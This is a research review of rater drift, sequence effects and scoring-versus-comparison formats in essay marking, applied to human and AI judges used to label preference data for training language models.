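Wolfe, Myford and colleagues (2007), in *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition*, studied people who score essays for Advanced Placement, a US program of college-level exams for high school students. Each essay normally gets a single rating, so nothing links one rater's scores to another's. The researchers had a panel of experienced raters agree on scores for benchmark essays, then distributed copies during the scoring session. They also recorded when each rater started and finished each packet. They looked for three types of change, which they call differential severity, differential accuracy and differential scale category use.

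Suppose a rater gives four benchmark essays their agreed scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8 in the morning. In the afternoon, the rater scores four more essays whose agreed scores are also 2, 4, 6 and 8. The table shows what each kind of drift might look like.

| Drift in | Afternoon scores | Average change | Range | Correlation with agreed scores | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 1, 3, 5, 7 | −1 | 6 | 1.00 | 6 of 6 |
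| Scale use | 4, 5, 5, 6 | 0 | 2 | 0.95 | 5 of 6, one tie |
| Accuracy | 4, 2, 8, 6 | 0 | 6 | 0.60 | 4 of 6, two reversed |

A rater's average difference from the agreed scores estimates severity, the range of the rater's scores shows how much of the scale the rater uses, and their correlation with the agreed scores is a simple measure of accuracy. With a many-facet Rasch model, the analyst can estimate each rater's severity and scale steps separately for each period, and check whether the scores fit the model worse in some periods than in others.

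Severity drift keeps all six pairs in order if both scores in each pair come from the afternoon. If a developer pairs a morning score with an afternoon one, the one-point drop puts the afternoon essay at a disadvantage, as if a harsher person had scored it. Accuracy drift reverses two pairs but leaves the average and the range unchanged, so a board that monitored only average scores would miss it.

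### Severity drifts in no consistent direction

The records don't show that raters grow steadily harsher as they tire. Baird, Hayes and colleagues (2013), in *Marker effects and examination reliability*, review earlier studies with conflicting results. In a study of schoolchildren's writing, nine raters grew harsher over a week and one grew more lenient. In another, 78 raters became slightly harsher over several weeks. In a third, raters of essays and clinical exams were harsher on their second or third half-day and then became less harsh, while raters of oral exams showed no significant change.

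Drift can also be an improvement. *Changes in the severity of marking as a function of number of scripts marked* (2009) analyzes quality checks from a national writing test in England. On the shorter writing task, experienced raters began 0.4 marks too harsh on average and new raters 0.9 marks too harsh. By the fifth check, the experienced raters were a quarter of a mark more lenient than at the start and the new raters were half a mark more lenient, which brought both groups closer to the experts' scores. Most other changes in average severity were not statistically significant. However, the raters knew that these were checks and that they could lose their jobs over poor results, so they may have taken more care than usual.

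Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated raters' severity in five successive periods of a California high school exam and found that the raters drifted toward the group's mean. Convergence makes different raters' scores easier to compare, but it doesn't make them accurate, since a group can converge on a standard that is too harsh. Chance could also explain part of the convergence, because a rater whose first estimate is extreme through bad luck will usually get a less extreme one the next time. To test whether feedback reduces drift, Hoskens and Wilson gave team leaders reports to pass on to their raters. The planned comparison with a control condition failed, which they attributed to contamination among the team leaders.

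Leckie and Baird (2011) studied England's national curriculum tests in *Rater effects on essay scoring*. As Baird, Hayes and colleagues summarize it, raters' severity didn't drift in any overall direction, but individual raters varied widely from one time to another. These swings don't bias a dataset toward harshness or leniency, but they add error to any pair whose scores come from different days.

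Drift made little difference to students' results in a large testing program covering several US states. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) summarizes a study in which three of the company's researchers, Palermo, Bunch and Ridge, compared raters' scores with experts' scores on benchmark responses in three consecutive administrations, from 2016 to 2018. Mathematics scoring was fairly stable, and raters became slightly harsher on short answers in English. On essays they became slightly harsher on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The cumulative effect on a student's result was less than one point, on test scales spanning 432 to 582 points.

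That is under a quarter of one percent of the range, but it is an average effect on a total score. Harshness on one trait can offset leniency on another, while a developer who trains on a single trait gets the full shift in that trait. The estimate also covers only severity, so raters could have become less accurate without changing it.

### Accuracy and use of the scale

Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, looked for the other two kinds of drift in scores from the 2002 Advanced Placement exam in English literature. Some raters' accuracy changed significantly as scoring went on, and others changed how they used the scale. Baird, Hayes and colleagues report that the study covered 101 raters and 28 benchmark essays, and that only a small proportion of raters drifted significantly in severity. Unstable raters usually deviated on a single check rather than as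 part of a trend. Retraining a rater would not fix a single bad check if it came from a lapse of attention or an unusual essay, as it could have.

Park (2011), in *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory*, simulated ten raters scoring 1,080 essays on a six-point scale, with two raters per essay, to find out which kind of drift does more damage. A statistical model then estimated each essay's true grade from the scores.

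| Change between two scoring occasions | Essays classified correctly, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Six raters become more lenient | 84.3% | 82.3% |
| Six raters become stricter | 84.3% | 82.5% |
| Four become stricter, five more lenient | 84.3% | 82.0% |
| Average discrimination doubles | 61.9% | 84.3% |

Severity drift barely mattered, while halving a panel's discrimination would take it from 84% correct to 62%. The comparison isn't quite fair because the two changes differ in size. For a typical rater, neighboring grades were four units apart and severity moved by one unit, so the shift was a quarter of a grade. Park also refitted the model on each occasion to estimate the new severities and adjust for them. The result therefore shows that moderate severity drift does little harm if someone keeps measuring it. Severity drift cancels even without measurement when one rater compares two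 responses, but lower discrimination still weakens the preference.

Real changes in discrimination are hard to establish. Park examined two tests that used the same raters repeatedly. On a teacher certification test, 32 raters showed no overall trend in severity or discrimination over seven administrations, although some individuals moved in each direction. On a high school writing test, 18 raters scored essays over twelve months, and the result depended on the statistical model. Under a model that assumes each essay belongs to one of four grades that the rater tries to tell apart, average discrimination rose from 5.8 in January to 8.9 in December. There was no trend under a second model, which assumes that essay quality is continuous and follows a bell curve.

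Most essays in the writing test received one of the two middle grades. In Park's simulations, the bell-curve model underestimated discrimination by about one point when grades bunched together like this, which favors the first model's account. But Park generated the simulated data from the first model, so that model had an advantage. It is still unclear whether the raters really became more discerning.

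### When one response affects the next score

A rater who has just read a terrible essay may score the next one too generously. This is a contrast effect, in which a score moves away from the quality of the previous response. In the opposite effect, assimilation, the score moves toward it. Park describes a 1984 experiment by Hughes and Keeling in which 156 first-year college students scored high school essays. The students gave higher scores to essays that followed poor ones, and providing model essays did not reduce the effect.

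Two neighboring responses might seem safe from this problem, since the same rater scores both within minutes. But each follows a different response. Suppose the rater scores some response X, then A, then B. If $m$ is the average quality of the responses and $\kappa$ is the strength of the contrast, the scores are

$$s_A=r_A-\kappa(r_X-m),\qquad s_B=r_B-\kappa(r_A-m)$$

and the gap between them is

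$$s_A-s_B=(r_A-r_B)+\kappa(r_A-r_X)$$

The average $m$ cancels, but the gap between A and B still depends on X's quality. With $\kappa=0.5$ and an outstanding X of quality 5, the gap becomes $1+0.5\times(2-5)=-0.5$, so B gets the higher score. Contrast lowers A's score by 1.5 logits relative to B's because A follows a better response than B does. With assimilation of the same strength ($\kappa=-0.5$), B wins if X is very poor, with a quality of −1. Correcting for the rater's overall severity cannot undo these reversals, because the error depends on the order of the responses.

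If the order is random, so that A comes first as often as B, the effect of X averages out and the average gap is $(r_A-r_B)(1+\kappa/2)$. That is 1.25 logits with this much contrast and 0.75 with this much assimilation, so the sequence effect widens or narrows the average gap without reversing it. Individual pairs can still be ranked in the wrong order.

A fixed order is more harmful. If a developer always shows a weak model's answer just before a strong model's, contrast raises the strong model's scores. Adding more raters would not fix this, because they would all be biased in the same direction.

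### Corrections that go stale

A developer's estimates of each rater's severity may become less useful within months. Harik, Clauser and colleagues (2009), in *An Examination of Rater Drift Within a Generalizability Theory Framework*, tested this on the clinical skills part of the US medical licensing exam. They estimated each rater's stringency at one point and used the estimates to adjust scores over the following months. The adjustments could lose much of their value over that time, and in some cases they became counterproductive. By Park's account, they worked well for one to two months but were ineffective or even harmful after five or six.

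An old correction can do harm because it adjusts scores for the rater's past severity instead of the present severity. Suppose B's rater was once 1.5 logits harsher than A's, and the developer still adds 1.5 to B's scores. If the two raters are now equally harsh, the correction raises B's score from 1 to 2.5, so B beats A's 2 when A should have won.

How long a correction remains useful depends on how well past severity predicts present severity. Let $h_0$ be a rater's severity when the developer measured it and $h_1$ the severity now, both relative to the panel's average. If both vary among raters with variance $\sigma^2$ and have a correlation of $\rho$, the error has variance $\sigma^2$ without a correction. With the old correction it has variance

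$$\operatorname{Var}(h_1-h_0)=2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

The error variance after applying the old correction is smaller than $\sigma^2$ only if $\rho$ is above one half. At a correlation of 0.8 the correction reduces the error variance by 60%, but at 0.3 it increases it by 40%. Multiplying the old estimate by $\rho$ first makes the variance $\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)$, which never exceeds $\sigma^2$. But a developer has to measure some raters again to learn $\rho$.

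The correlation between raters' severity in one year and the next can be well below one half. Baird, Hayes and colleagues analyzed three years of geography and psychology exams in England. They found no sign of drift within a year's marking period, but between years, raters' severity correlated only moderately in geography and not significantly in psychology. The raters on these exams differed little in severity, which makes a high correlation less likely and also leaves less for a correction to fix.

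*The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) follows the raters of a national English exam from 2002 to 2014. Individual raters' severity and consistency varied from year to year. The group as a whole was more stable when its members stayed, and an influx of newcomers made past data less useful for prediction.

One reason may be that raters pick up their standards from the people who train them. Baird, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Rater Accuracy and Training Group Effects in Expert and Supervisor-Based Monitoring Systems*, examined checks on 567 raters in 110 teams. When they compared raters' scores with the scores of each exam's principal examiner, differences between training teams accounted for 16% of the unexplained variation in accuracy, and differences between raters in the same team accounted for 6%. A new team leader could therefore shift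 many raters at once, and comparing those raters with one another would not reveal the shift.

### Rescoring old responses

To track rater drift, testing organizations have raters rescore some old responses. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) show in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* that the usual test, which compares the average new score with the average old one, can indicate drift where there is none.

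As an extreme example, suppose that when someone rescores old responses, each gets a 1 or a 2 with equal probability, whatever its first score. The new average is then 1.5. If 90 of 100 selected responses first got a 2, the old average was 1.9, and raters seem to have become stricter. If only 20 first got a 2, the old average was 1.2, and the same raters seem to have become more lenient. A milder version of this occurs whenever scores are partly luck, because a response with an unusually high first score tends to get a lower one the second time.

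Organizations often rescore equal numbers of responses from each point on the scale so that the sample includes enough rare scores. In Donoghue and Sgammato's simulations, this design produced far too many false alarms unless each score was equally common originally. A sample that matched the original distribution of scores did not have this problem.

They also describe a comparison that works with any sample, as long as some of the old responses received a second score at the time. The analyst takes all responses with a first score of, say, 4, and compares the second scores they got then with the scores they get now. Luck in the first score affects both sets equally, so any difference between them points to drift. The analyst repeats this for every first score and combines the results. The method's false alarm rate was about 2%, below the intended 5%.

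Even so, it mainly detects changes in severity. In the version that performed best, the size of the severity shift explained 81% of the variation in detection rates, and the combination of old and new discrimination explained 3%. This is expected because the test compares averages, but Wolfe, Moulder and Myford found a similar result with a different method in *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT) using a Rasch multi-faceted rating* (2001). In simulated data, they could usually identify raters who had begun to overuse or avoid the middle of the scale when the effect was moderate or large. They were more likely than not to detect practice and fatigue effects only when those effects were very large. The rarity of accuracy drift in exam records is therefore weak evidence that raters stay accurate.

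Rescoring also has to be blind. Baird, Meadows and colleagues checked the same raters in two ways. On exams with detailed marking schemes, the typical rater was 1.4 percentage points away from the principal examiner's score, but only 1.0 away from the score of a supervisor who could see the rater's original mark. On exams that call for one overall judgment, the differences were 2.7 and 2.0. Supervisors who know the first score probably give one closer to it, which makes the rater look more accurate.

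### Checking people who compare AI responses

These studies all concern exam raters, and none records how a person's choices between two AI responses change over months. Exam raters also work with marking schemes, training and supervision that preference raters may lack. The findings apply most directly to developers who score each response separately and subtract the scores. For direct comparisons, the studies give little indication of the size of the problem, because most of them measure the one kind of drift that affects both responses equally and so cancels out.

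Planting known responses does carry over to raters. A developer can show raters the same pair months apart and count how often they repeat their choice, though even a stable rater won't always do so. Between responses A and B, a rater who picks A 73% of the time repeats an earlier choice only 61% of the time. If the rater later tires and picks A 55% of the time, the repeat rate falls to 52%. Counting how often the rater picks A, the answer experts agreed on, gives a clearer signal because that rate falls from 73% to 55%.

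If a rater gradually comes to favor flattery, their accuracy on pairs of plain answers stays the same, so only benchmark pairs that include flattering wrong answers would reveal the change.

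## Experiments with people: scoring one response or comparing two

A developer can avoid differences in how harshly raters score by asking them to compare two responses instead of scoring each one separately. But seeing two responses together may change what raters notice, which could replace one corruption with another.

### The case for comparison

Walland and Benton's *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* (2026) traces the case for comparison to L. L. Thurstone, who argued in 1927 that people are better at comparing things than at judging them one at a time. His work led to comparative judgment, an exam method in which examiners repeatedly pick the better of two essays and a statistical model such as Bradley–Terry turns their choices into scores. Supporters also cite Donald Laming's 1984 paper on the relativity of "absolute" judgments, according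 to Gill's *The concurrent validity of Comparative Judgement outcomes compared with marks* (2022).

Much of the evidence in favor of comparison comes from workplaces. Heneman (1986) pooled 23 studies that checked supervisors' ratings against measured results. The ratings correlated more strongly with results when supervisors judged employees relative to one another than when they used an absolute scale. Combining several ratings also gave a stronger correlation than asking for one overall rating, so some of the benefit may come from collecting more judgments.

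Goffin and Olson reach a similar conclusion in *Is It All Relative?*, a review that also covers social and personality psychology. In *Taking Advantage of Social Comparisons in Performance Appraisal*, Goffin, Johnston and colleagues (2009) tested the relative percentile method, in which raters place each person on a percentile scale relative to others. In their study of 170 managers, adding these ratings to absolute ratings improved predictions of the managers' results at an assessment center.

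Raters may not prefer the format that produces better ratings. In *Rating accuracy, leniency, and rater perceptions when using the RPM and BARS*, Feeney, Daljeet and colleagues (2024) had 152 people rate videotaped performances with both the relative percentile method and an absolute scale that described typical behavior at each level. The relative method reduced leniency, but participants thought the absolute scale was fairer and more accurate.

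The advantage of comparisons in the workplace could come entirely from removing differences in how severely supervisors rate. If each supervisor rates a different team, a lenient supervisor raises a whole team's scores, which weakens the link between absolute ratings and results. Comparisons would then do better even if they didn't help anyone judge quality more accurately.

### Comparisons rebuilt from exam marks

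In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, Benton and Gallacher (2018) found a way to separate these explanations, using 150 essays from an English exam for 16-year-olds. Sixteen examiners had compared random pairs of essays, with each essay appearing in about 13 comparisons. Another 17 examiners had each marked all 150 essays out of 40.

For every real comparison, Benton and Gallacher looked up the marks that one of the 17 markers had given the same two essays. They counted the essay with the higher mark as the winner and broke ties at random. They then fitted the same kind of statistical model to the real and rebuilt comparisons and checked how well the resulting scores predicted the students' other English results.

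| Source of the essay scores | Judgments per essay | Correlation with coursework | Correlation with literature results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real comparisons | 13.4 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Comparisons rebuilt from marks | 13.4 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| One mark | 1 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| One mark, adjusted for the marker's average and spread | 1 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Two marks, adjusted in the same way | 2 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
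| Average of all 17 marks | 17 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

With fewer than 130 students, each correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.06, so the real and rebuilt comparisons did about equally well. Seeing two essays together did not make examiners noticeably better at picking the stronger one. More judgments helped, as did adjusting for how each marker used the scale.

Each rebuilt comparison used two marks from the same marker, so the marker's severity cancelled out there too. The result also supports deriving the Bradley–Terry model from the Rasch model, which assumes that a rater judges each response independently. At least for these examiners, two independent marks were about as informative as a direct comparison.

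Examiners took 3.5 minutes to compare two essays and, by their own estimates, about 7 minutes to mark one. Each comparison judged both essays, so comparing produced judgments about four times as fast. But making 13 comparisons per essay took more than 20 minutes of examiners' time for each essay, while two marks took about 14 minutes and predicted the other results at least as well.

Gill also tested marks against direct comparisons on single decisions, which was harder for marks because the two essays or exam papers in each pair were usually marked by different people. Differences in the markers' severity could distort the marks but not the direct comparisons. Even so, in 16 of 20 datasets, the higher mark predicted students' other results better than the direct comparison did. In Gill's largest set of English language comparisons, with 772 pairs, the correlation was 0.47 for marks and 0.37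 for direct comparisons. One geography paper showed the opposite, with 0.20 for marks and 0.47 for comparisons. Several of the datasets came from the same studies, so 16 out of 20 is weaker evidence than it appears.

Gill suggests that quick comparisons may be less accurate than marks or may reward different skills. If they reward different skills, using marks as the standard would put comparisons at a disadvantage. Walland and Benton checked for this and found that comparisons predicted performance on a second essay no better when examiners had also scored that essay by comparison than when they had marked it.

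The mark scheme may explain why marks did so well. In an earlier study, Gill and Bramley found that examiners made better relative judgments than absolute ones, but those examiners had no mark scheme for their absolute judgments. Gill points out that marking with a scheme also means comparing, because the examiner compares the work with a fixed description. People who score AI responses from 1 to 7 with only brief guidelines may therefore benefit more from comparing responses than trained examiners who have a mark scheme do.

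A simple scoring scheme can be enough. Walland and Benton asked 15 examiners to judge essays by several methods, including one in which they only assigned each essay to broad levels for content and technical accuracy. Three such scores per essay and ten comparisons per essay both had a correlation of 0.71 with performance on a similar essay, but for 1,000 essays the scores would take 157 hours and the comparisons 304. The researchers used different essays for each method, and the differences in prediction between methods that combined several judgments per essay weren't statistically significant, so the clearest advantage of the level scores was speed.

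### When the format reverses the order

An overall correlation can hide changes in what raters pay attention to. To look for such changes, Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 112 students to imagine hiring a programmer who would use a language called KY. Some students saw two candidates together, and others saw only one. All of them stated the salary they would pay. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, report the average offers:

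| Candidate | KY programs written | Grade average, out of 5 | Offer when seen together | Offer when seen alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More experienced | 70 | 3.0 | $33,200 | $26,800 |
| Better grades | 10 | 4.9 | $31,200 | $32,700 |

Students who saw both candidates offered more money to the experienced one, but among students who saw only one candidate, the one with better grades got higher offers. Hsee assigned students to the versions at random, so the reversal doesn't depend on one group being harsher. The $2,000 gap among students who saw both could be due to chance (p = 0.1), but the change between the two formats is very unlikely to be (p < 0.001).

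Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate without a comparison. The students knew what a grade average of 4.9 meant at their own university, but had little idea whether 10 programs was a lot. They rated their ability to judge grades at 3.7 on a four-point scale, and their ability to judge experience at 2.1. Seeing 10 programs next to 70 made the difference in experience meaningful.

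The salaries show how large this effect was. Let $E$ be the value in dollars of the experienced candidate's extra programs and $G$ the value of the other candidate's better grades. If students who see one candidate give experience only a fraction $\lambda$ of its full weight, the two gaps are

$$E-G=2{,}000,\qquad \lambda E-G=-5{,}900$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $(1-\lambda)E=7{,}900$. If the value of grades stayed the same, seeing both candidates added \$7,900 to the value of the difference in experience. The order reverses whenever $G$ lies between $\lambda E$ and $E$.

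Judging one option at a time thus compresses differences on some attributes more than on others, depending on what the rater already knows. Hsee and colleagues give the example of two business school applicants who scored 610 and 590 on an admissions test. A rater who sees them separately and knows only that higher is better will rate them about the same. If the rater knows that the average is 600, one score looks good and the other bad, but if the average is 500, both look good. The 20-point gap also seems larger when scores range from 550 to 650 than when they range from 400 to 800. When the applicants appear together, anyone can see that 610 is better.

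Judging options separately sometimes leads to a clear mistake. Hsee (1998) found that when each person saw only one set of dishes, people valued a set of 24 intact pieces more than a set with the same 24 pieces, 7 more intact ones and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one, which makes sense because it includes everything in the smaller set.

Other cases have no obvious right answer. Hsee and colleagues describe an experiment by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White on settling a dispute with a neighbor. When people saw two settlements together, 75% preferred $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbor over $500 each. When they rated the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher. People can easily recognize an equal split on its own, but they need a comparison to notice the extra $100. Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring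 B to A* (2018) gives an example that Cass Sunstein collected about two candidates for Congress. One would create 5,000 jobs but has a misdemeanor conviction, and the other would create 1,000 and has no convictions. People tend to value the second candidate more when they judge each alone, and the first when they judge both together. Seeing both candidates makes the number of jobs easier to judge, but it doesn't show how much a conviction should matter.

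Developers can reduce this effect without switching to comparisons. Hsee produced or eliminated reversals by changing how easily people could evaluate an attribute on its own. Giving raters a few reference responses should similarly help them judge how complete or detailed a single response is. Scoring several responses to the same prompt in a row may already help, since Hsee and colleagues note that people may remember earlier options and compare later ones with them. But this can also produce the contrast effects found among exam raters.

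### Choosing puts more weight on the most important attribute

The wording of the question can matter even when people see both options throughout. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (2012, first published in 1988) compared choosing with matching, a task in which people fill in a missing figure to make two options equally attractive. When people then choose between the matched options, they tend to pick the one that is better on the attribute they consider more important, even though they should have no consistent favorite. This is called the prominence effect.

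*The Prominence Effect in Healthcare Priority Setting* shows how strong this effect can be. Its 1,348 participants imagined they were policymakers weighing medical treatments that differed in health risk and cost. They first used matching to make pairs of treatments equally attractive. When they later chose between the treatments, members of the public picked the one with the lower health risk in 92% of choices, and experts in 84%. If the matched values had reflected what people wanted when choosing, neither treatment should have had such a large advantage.

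Fischer and Hawkins (1993) connected this effect to rating scales in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*. People were most likely to favor the option that was better on the most important attribute when they chose between two options or stated how strongly they preferred one. They were least likely to favor it when they adjusted one option until it was as good as the other, or named the amount of money each option was worth to them. Rating scales fell in between.

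This suggests that in AI training, a rater who cares most about accuracy may choose a slightly more accurate answer over a much clearer one, yet score the clearer answer higher. Asking raters whether an answer is "slightly" or "much" better probably wouldn't remove this gap between choices and scores, because judgments of preference strength showed the same tendency as choices. Asking for amounts of money, as Whitfill and Slocum propose, might rank the answers differently from simple choices.

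According to *Validity of comparative judgment scores*, a study of argumentative writing, people who compare texts rely on the most salient and critical differences between them. An easily noticed difference can therefore decide a comparison even when another attribute is more important.

### People who scored and compared AI responses

*Peering Through Preferences*, one of the first studies to test both formats on AI responses, had separate groups of 13 people score and compare the same 500 pairs. The two formats gave the same result, counting a tie as a result, for only 41% of pairs. Unrelated formats would have agreed on about 33% by chance.

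Most of the inconsistency came from the 45% of pairs in which one format produced a winner and the other a tie. The formats produced opposite winners in another 14% of pairs, about a third of those in which both produced a winner. The inconsistencies involving ties would weaken a learned preference or remove a pair from the data, but they wouldn't reverse the label.

Ordinary disagreement between people could account for much of this. When people compared responses, agreement between one annotator's choices and the majority of three others was 63%, with half credit when only one side chose a tie. Agreement between the formats, scored the same way, is also 63%. The formats may still have had some effect, because the researchers combined three people's judgments in each format, which should be more stable than one person's.

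The annotators' explanations suggest that those who compared responses looked for different things from those who scored them separately. In one example, people who compared two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while people who scored them penalized the dense one for not following the instructions. In another of the paper's examples, people scored the denser response higher but chose the more accurate one in a comparison.

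Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had the same people use both formats, which removed the difference between groups. Thirty-three computer science students judged 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's public dataset, with two students per pair. Each student scored the responses individually and also compared them, doing the two tasks at different times and in a different order.

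| Judgments compared | Same verdict | Opposite winners |
|---|---|---|
| Two students, both scoring | 54% | 14% |
| Two students, both comparing | 59% | 19% |
| One student, scoring and comparing | 60% | 12% |

Students agreed with one another about as much when they gave scores as when they made comparisons, so the study provides no evidence that comparisons are more reliable. This fits the exam results. Differences in severity between students can't explain it either, because each verdict derived from scores compared two scores from the same student.

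Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two formats may measure different things, because students often disagreed with their own earlier verdicts. But no student repeated the same format, so the study can't separate the format's effect from ordinary inconsistency. Even a stable rater often reverses a choice between two similar responses, so random inconsistency could easily produce opposite winners in 12% of pairs.

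Pairs that caused strong disagreement in one format mostly didn't in the other, with an overlap of about 25%. Dsouza and Kovatchev take this as evidence that the difficulty depends more on the format than on the responses. But with only two students per pair, one careless answer can create a strong disagreement, so we should expect a low overlap even if the format makes no difference.

The choice of format can also affect how good a trained model appears to be. *Peering Through Preferences* trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, both from an AI judge. Each reward model picked the best of 64 responses, and people judged the picks against responses from an older OpenAI model. When people compared responses directly, using the comparison-trained reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and using the score-trained one raised it by 5.3. When people scored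 the responses separately, the gains were 4.3 points for the comparison-trained model and 5.0 for the score-trained one. These two gains are practically equal, since with 553 prompts each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points. Training on comparisons showed an advantage only when people also used comparisons to evaluate the result.

### Length is easy to compare

If Hsee's explanation is right, length should matter more when people compare two responses than when they score one. Few people know whether 300 words is long for instructions on descaling a kettle, but anyone can see when one answer is twice as long as another. If the extra words are padding, comparing the answers makes length easier to judge even though it shouldn't count.

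Suppose response A is one logit better than B, but B has 200 extra words of padding. A rater who sees the responses separately adds 0.2 logits per 100 words, so A still leads by 0.6. If seeing them together raises the bonus to 0.6 logits per 100 words, B leads by 0.2, so the comparison reverses the preference even though it removes the rater's severity.

Scoring the responses separately is not necessarily safer, because B would also win if A's rater were 1.5 logits harsher than B's. In this example, the developer gets the right order only if the same rater scores both responses separately on the same occasion. The rater's severity then affects both scores equally, and the rater's attention isn't drawn to length, but a missing step may also be harder to notice.

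The predicted bias toward length did not appear in two of the studies that looked for it. Benton and Gallacher found that the link between essay length and scores was similar whether examiners compared essays or marked them one at a time. In *Peering Through Preferences*, the responses that people chose and those they rejected had the same average length, 49.5 words, and scores given to single responses didn't rise with length either. But the examiners had years of practice with that exam, and the AI responses were limited to 128 tokens (about 100 words). Neither study shows how less experienced people would choose between a concise answer and one several times as long.

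## Audits of AI judges

An AI judge can score every response in a dataset several times and compare each pair in both orders, which is impractical for most human panels. Auditors can therefore measure a judge's severity, biases and random variation separately, without relying on a statistical model to fill gaps in the data.

Most audits examine a judge's verdicts without training a model on them, so we have to infer from the kind of fault how it would affect a learned preference. How often the fault occurs is a poor guide, because strong selection can favor rare errors, as in the earlier flattery example.

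### Severity and the order of essays

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national high school exam three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of the models also scored 1,400 English essays. Sunkavalli fixed the main hypotheses and tests before collecting the data. The data came to more than 100,000 scoring events and cost about $460 to collect.

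The judges differed far more in severity than trained people do. Llama 3.3 70B scored the Brazilian essays 30 points higher on average than people did, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower. On the English essays, the averages of two trained raters differed by about 1% of the scale, while those of the most lenient and harshest judges differed by 15–33%. Eleven judges will have wider extremes than two raters, but the standard deviation of severity was also 8 to 15 times as large among the judges.

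A correlation can't detect these differences, because adding a constant to every score leaves the correlation unchanged. All twelve judges had correlations of 0.47 to 0.56 with the human scores.

A judge's severity cancels out when it scores both essays in a comparison, but not when a developer applies a fixed cut-off. With a pass mark of 600 and the human scores taken as correct, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays. After Sunkavalli adjusted the judge's average using 100 essays with human scores, wrongful fails fell to 10%, but wrongful passes rose from 1% to 16%.

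The judges also disagreed about order. Differences between essays on the same topic accounted for 57% of the variance in scores, and differences in the judges' severity for 17%. Another 14% came from judges being unusually harsh or lenient toward particular essays, which doesn't cancel when one judge compares two essays. If scores follow a bell curve, these figures imply that two judges would order about 21% of same-topic pairs differently, even after enough repeat scoring to average out random variation. The real share may be lower, because some of the 14% could come from judges who spread their scores more widely than others, which doesn't change the order.

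Some AI judges may also compress differences in quality. On the Brazilian essays, the judges scored the weakest fifth 62 points higher than human raters did and the strongest fifth 216 points lower. Chance errors in the human scores would produce part of this pattern, as they do when raters rescore old responses. To avoid this, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one human rater's scores and compared the judges' scores with the other rater's. The judges compressed the scale on two of the four essay sets, left it about the same on a third and stretched it on the fourth. Compression would weaken a learned preference without reversing it.

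The judges showed more halo than human raters in one comparison and less in another. After Sunkavalli removed what the Rasch model could explain, the judges' sub-scores on the Brazilian essays had an average correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.15 for trained raters on the English essays. But when judges and raters scored the same English essays on the same traits, the judges' correlations were lower. Their median was 0.19 on one essay set, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two raters, and 0.37 on the other, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. The raters' figures had risen because the new analysis also included the judges, so figures from different analyses aren't comparable. Sunkavalli considers it an open question whether judges are more prone to halo than people.

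Asking for each sub-score in a separate call roughly halved halo in the cheaper models. This matters most to developers who train on a single criterion, such as accuracy, because halo can then reverse a preference.

### Replacing the judge

Companies update their models often, and every update that Sunkavalli tested changed the judge's severity. Some updates made the judge harsher and others made it more lenient, even within one family of models.

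| Update | Change in average score | Correlation with human scores, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.51, 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.51, 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.55, 0.56 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47, 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50, 0.53 |

The correlations hardly changed, so the new versions ranked the essays about as accurately as the old ones, but they may have ranked them differently. Two sets of scores that correlate at 0.51 and 0.53 with a third could correlate with each other at anywhere from −0.46 to almost 1.

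Changes in individual essays' scores are more informative. If an update only made a judge more generous or harsher overall, every essay's score would change by the same amount, apart from random variation of about 35 points for a typical judge. The actual changes had standard deviations of 47 to 104 points, depending on the update. The quality of essays on the same topic had a standard deviation of about 117 points, so the larger changes would have reversed the order of some pairs, unless they came entirely from the judge using a wider or narrower range of scores.

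Mixing scores from before and after a judge is updated can reverse a preference, even if each version ranks the essays correctly. Suppose essay A deserves 60 points more than essay B. If Sonnet 4.5 scores B and Sonnet 4.6, which is 133 points harsher, scores A, then A scores 73 points below B.

The safest remedy is to rescore the old responses with the new judge. The old judge may no longer be available to score new responses, as happened when Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 partway through the study. To check for a shift, a developer can have both versions score the same essays. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but the smallest shift required about 100.

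A more capable judge isn't necessarily more accurate on a given task. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested increasingly large versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 and successive releases of MiniMax's M2 on four datasets with known verdicts. Going from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters raised Qwen3's accuracy on LLMBar, a deliberately tricky dataset, from 46% to 62%. None of the nine tests between neighboring MiniMax releases showed a reliable difference, and no judge was the best on all four datasets. If an AI system's score changes after its developer replaces the judge, the new judge might be more accurate, have a different bias or fail on different kinds of questions, or the software might read its verdicts differently. Yang and colleagues point out that accuracy figures alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

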